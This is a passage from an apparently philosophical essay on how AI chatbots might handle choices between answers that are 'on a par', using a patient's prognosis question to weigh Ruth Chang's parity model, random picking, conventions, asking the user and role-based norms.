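| Always send A | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Send A or B at random | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Always send a compromise (6.4 for completeness, 5.4 for gentleness) | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Ask, then send the answer that suits her | The cost of the question | The cost of the question |

A fixed convention and random picking do equally well on average. Under the convention, the patients who lose out are always those who would be better off with B, while random picking puts every patient at the same risk. The convention is more predictable, and a developer can publish it so that people can object. With random picking, a patient who asks twice may get a frank reply and then one that seems evasive. Keeping both kinds of answer likely has the same drawback, unless the model also learns from her messages which kind she wants.

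At every weight, at least one of A and B beats the compromise. A check that compares two answers at a time would miss this, because the compromise beats A at a weight of 0.4 and B at a weight of 0.6, so neither outranks it. Random picking needs a similar safeguard. If the model can write A+, the version of A with the helpline number, it should never pick A, even though B doesn't outrank A.

Offering both answers works well for two meeting summaries, since the user can glance at them and keep one. But if the patient sees A and B side by side, she reads about the complications anyway, which defeats the purpose of B's gentler wording. The chatbot would have to describe the two answers without giving them, in effect asking her how much she wants to know.

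Asking is worthwhile if the burden on her is less than about 0.15 points, or 0.75 if patients differ widely. If she replies "Tell me everything", A is the better answer. Both thresholds assume that each patient's priorities favour one answer. If her priorities leave A and B unranked, asking only leaves her with the hard choice.

### Chang's case against flipping a coin

Ruth Chang thinks hard choices should go to a person. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter of the 2024 collection *AI Morality*, she argues that machines need to recognise when options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She contrasts this with three situations where she thinks the relation between the options always permits people to select arbitrarily.

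Chang compares options under uncertainty to two black boxes. Incomparable options fall outside the scope of rational choice, so choosing at random is permissible. If a concept is vague, people may arbitrarily make it more precise in one way or another. But when options are on a par, she holds that this relation never permits a coin flip.

The claim about uncertainty is too strong. A chatbot that is unsure which of two doses is correct shouldn't flip a coin if it can look the dose up, or if one is much more likely to be right. The claim about vagueness supports following a convention more than picking at random. If a developer makes "more helpful" precise by giving completeness a weight of 0.6, the chatbot has to send A every time. Flipping a coin for each patient would change what "more helpful" means from one patient to the next.

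If Chang is right, a chatbot may pick arbitrarily when the criterion is vague but not when the answers are on a par. Labels don't distinguish these cases, so the developer often won't know whether picking is permissible. Treating doubtful cases as parity is a reasonable precaution when asking the user takes little effort.

Kangyu Wang rejects the rule even for clear cases of parity. If someone can't rank Lisbon against Barcelona for a holiday, Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to pick one arbitrarily, though this would often be unfitting for Sartre's student. By this standard, a coin flip seems fine for choosing between two summaries of a routine meeting but harder to defend in the patient's case.

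In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, the interviewer objects that forced rankings would lead to bad decisions only in hard cases. Chang replies with the example of well-meaning parents who decide their child's career, whom she marries and where she lives. Each decision may be reasonable, but the child never exercises her agency. Chang adds that when options are on a par, people can create reasons for choosing one by committing to it, and machines can't make such commitments. People can also drift into the easiest option, which she thinks would be a shame.

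The comparison is a better fit for a chatbot that chooses people's careers than for one that chooses between meeting summaries. It applies to the patient to some extent, because it is partly up to her how much she learns about her illness and when.

### The Parity Model project

Wang quotes Ruth Chang as writing that a machine should "halt its processing and await human input" when it finds that options are on a par. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), Chang calls this the parity model of AI, and the person who takes over may either commit to an option or drift.

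Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to develop the idea, funded by a British government grant for AI safety. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* gives the project's title as *AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model* and its leaders as Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes. In one application, recruitment, the system ranks candidates by programmed criteria and flags hard choices for the hiring committee. The committee then says which values matter most in that situation, and its answer affects both the decision and how the algorithm behaves later.

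The team is also building a prototype app based on language models. A user describes a decision, and the app identifies whether it is a hard choice, goes through the values at stake and asks what she could commit to. The faculty's undated account describes the project's aims and its prototypes, which use simplified "toy" models, but gives no results. In the February 2026 interview, Chang says developers still need to do the redesign, which she expects to be expensive.

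In the recruitment design, once the committee's answer changes the algorithm, a commitment made about two candidates becomes a convention for later ones. The system may then stop flagging similar choices, even though the next committee might have committed differently.

### Who can make the commitment

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's theory to argue that there are some choices AI can't and shouldn't resolve, partly because a single numerical objective can't represent options that are on a par. Goodman also argues that people's choices can't fully reveal what they value, because people create some of their reasons by committing to an option.

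His main example is an algorithm that scores job applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose result he cites, considered three conditions for treating men and women fairly. Scores should be calibrated, so that about 70% of the men who score 0.7 are good candidates, and about 70% of the women who do. Good candidates should have the same average score in both groups, and so should poor candidates. If m is the share of good candidates in a group, x their average score and y the average score of poor candidates, calibration requires

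m·x + (1 − m)·y = m

If the two groups have different values of m but the same x and y, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. The conditions therefore conflict unless the groups have equal shares of good candidates or the algorithm predicts perfectly.

Goodman concludes that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The proof shows that an employer has to give something up, but it doesn't establish parity. One condition might still matter more in hiring, and Goodman doesn't apply the small-improvement test to the definitions. Although he reserves the commitment for people, he accepts that developers can then build the chosen definition into a system. A developer could likewise commit to frankness and train a chatbot to follow that policy.

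In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that developers can settle a hard choice on anyone's behalf by using normative powers, the authority by which people create reasons and duties through promises or decisions. They agree that robots lack these powers. Designers can program a robot always to choose option P over option R, but they question whether doing so exercises that authority. They compare it to designing a faulty voting machine, which pre-empts the voters' decision but is not itself a vote. The robot would also no longer identify the choice as hard, and it could face a new hard choice when a slightly better version of R becomes available.

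This last objection depends on how the designers write the convention. "Send A rather than B" leaves open what to do when the model can also write B+, the version of B with the helpline number. A weight of 0.6 on completeness settles that case and every other pair that differs only in completeness and gentleness. Hard choices could still arise when answers differ in a way the weights don't cover, such as whether they encourage the patient to seek a second opinion.

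Laitinen and Sahlgren also see problems with leaving the commitment to users, though users seem better placed to make it. A user's settings can conflict in a case she didn't foresee, and a delivery robot that stops to phone her isn't fully autonomous. They leave open whether a robot could treat the unranked options as good enough and choose between them by coin flip. Their worry about phoning the user is weaker for a chatbot, which is already talking to her and can ask a question without interrupting another task.

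### Deferring, picking and resolving

Kangyu Wang thinks Chang gives too little weight to why people delegate choices. A self-driving car may face many hard choices between safety, comfort and progress on a single trip. Handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. Wang thinks it makes more sense to focus on decisions that are neither frequent nor urgent.

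Asking the patient once how much detail she wants seems reasonable. The chatbot could remember her answer, since asking before every reply would soon make it useless. If her answer improves ten later replies by 0.15 points each, the total gain is 1.5 points, so asking is worthwhile if it loses less than that. She should be able to change the setting, because she may want less detail than usual on the day of a bad test result.

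When asking isn't practical, a system can pick arbitrarily or try to resolve the choice itself. Wang defines resolving as going from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. Sartre's student could do this by reconsidering what matters to him, and would become a somewhat different person. Wang argues that AI agents have no comparable way to change their own objectives. Some systems modify their reward models, but they follow learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem, and accepts that the claim rests on expert judgment about current technology, not on a proof.

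A chatbot can weigh frankness against kindness at length and then recommend one. In Wang's sense, this resolves the choice only if the deliberation changes the chatbot's objectives. The chatbot could just as well be following a preference it had already learned in training. A system that averages its reward models also selects an answer without resolving the choice.

It isn't clear that developers should want AI agents to resolve hard choices. An agent that can revise its priorities may adopt ones people don't share, and its decisions may become harder to explain. But Wang suggests that randomising partly releases an agent from responsibility, because its internal states no longer determine the outcome. An agent that people hold accountable might therefore need to resolve such choices. This matters only if AI agents can be accountable, and Wang notes that most philosophers seem to doubt that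 they can. For the patient's chatbot, the developer remains accountable for choosing to randomise.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade values off on one scale. An AI system should instead meet the standards of its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system with a narrow job would follow criteria for that job, while a general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant.

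Specifying the system's role can supply an instruction that "more helpful" left out. In the patient's case, a hospital's information service might have a duty to list the known complications, which favours A, while a support line for newly diagnosed people might start with what the caller can absorb, which favours B. The two services would give the patient different answers, but neither would be ranking the answers wrongly, because they have different jobs.

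Wang replies that role-specific norms can themselves lead to options that nobody can rank. A good general assistant should be both candid and considerate, but its role may not determine how to weigh candour against comfort. Wang also points out that preference data are plentiful, while the alternatives tend to rely on experts and so may be less democratic. The negotiations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose are meant to include everyone affected, but participants could agree that an assistant should be candid and considerate and still not agree on how much weight to give each.

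Wang is right that roles don't remove incomparability, but goes too far in concluding that this blocks the proposal. Some norms are about procedure. An assistant can follow the rule "Before giving a frightening prognosis, find out how much the person wants to know" to decide what to do next without ranking A and B. A group that can't agree on a weight might well agree on that rule. The assistant would still need a default for a patient who doesn't answer.

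### Small stakes and large numbers

Picking at random seems harmless when little depends on the result and the user can easily ask for something else. For example, a person who gets the longer of two meeting summaries can request a shorter one. But a developer who sets a default for every user is choosing many summaries at once. Flanigan and Si call such a policy a decision rule, which assigns an output to every possible input.

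An annotator might reasonably think it makes no difference whether one routine summary leaves out who objected, yet object strongly to a rule that leaves this out of every summary, because dissent would then disappear from an organisation's records. Picking at random wouldn't solve this, since only some records would then mention objections. The organisation should be able to choose the format itself.

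Suppose a million newly diagnosed patients ask the question, with weights spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. If the chatbot always sends A, about 500,000 of them get the answer that suits them less, at an average loss of 0.3 points each. Picking at random leaves the same expected number worse off, but it doesn't always disadvantage people who need a gentler start. If frankness made some patients avoid their doctors, always sending A would also expose everyone to that harm and leave no comparison group for detecting it.

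That is some reason to keep both kinds of answer in use, though a developer who studied the difference would be experimenting on patients and should ask for their consent. A better policy for this question is to ask how much the patient wants to know, remember her reply, and use a published default if she gives none. The default could be B with a clear offer of the full account, because reading A can't be undone, and a patient who gets B first can still ask for it. This reason holds even if B isn't the more helpful answer, but not if B leaves out something she needs to act on before her next appointment.
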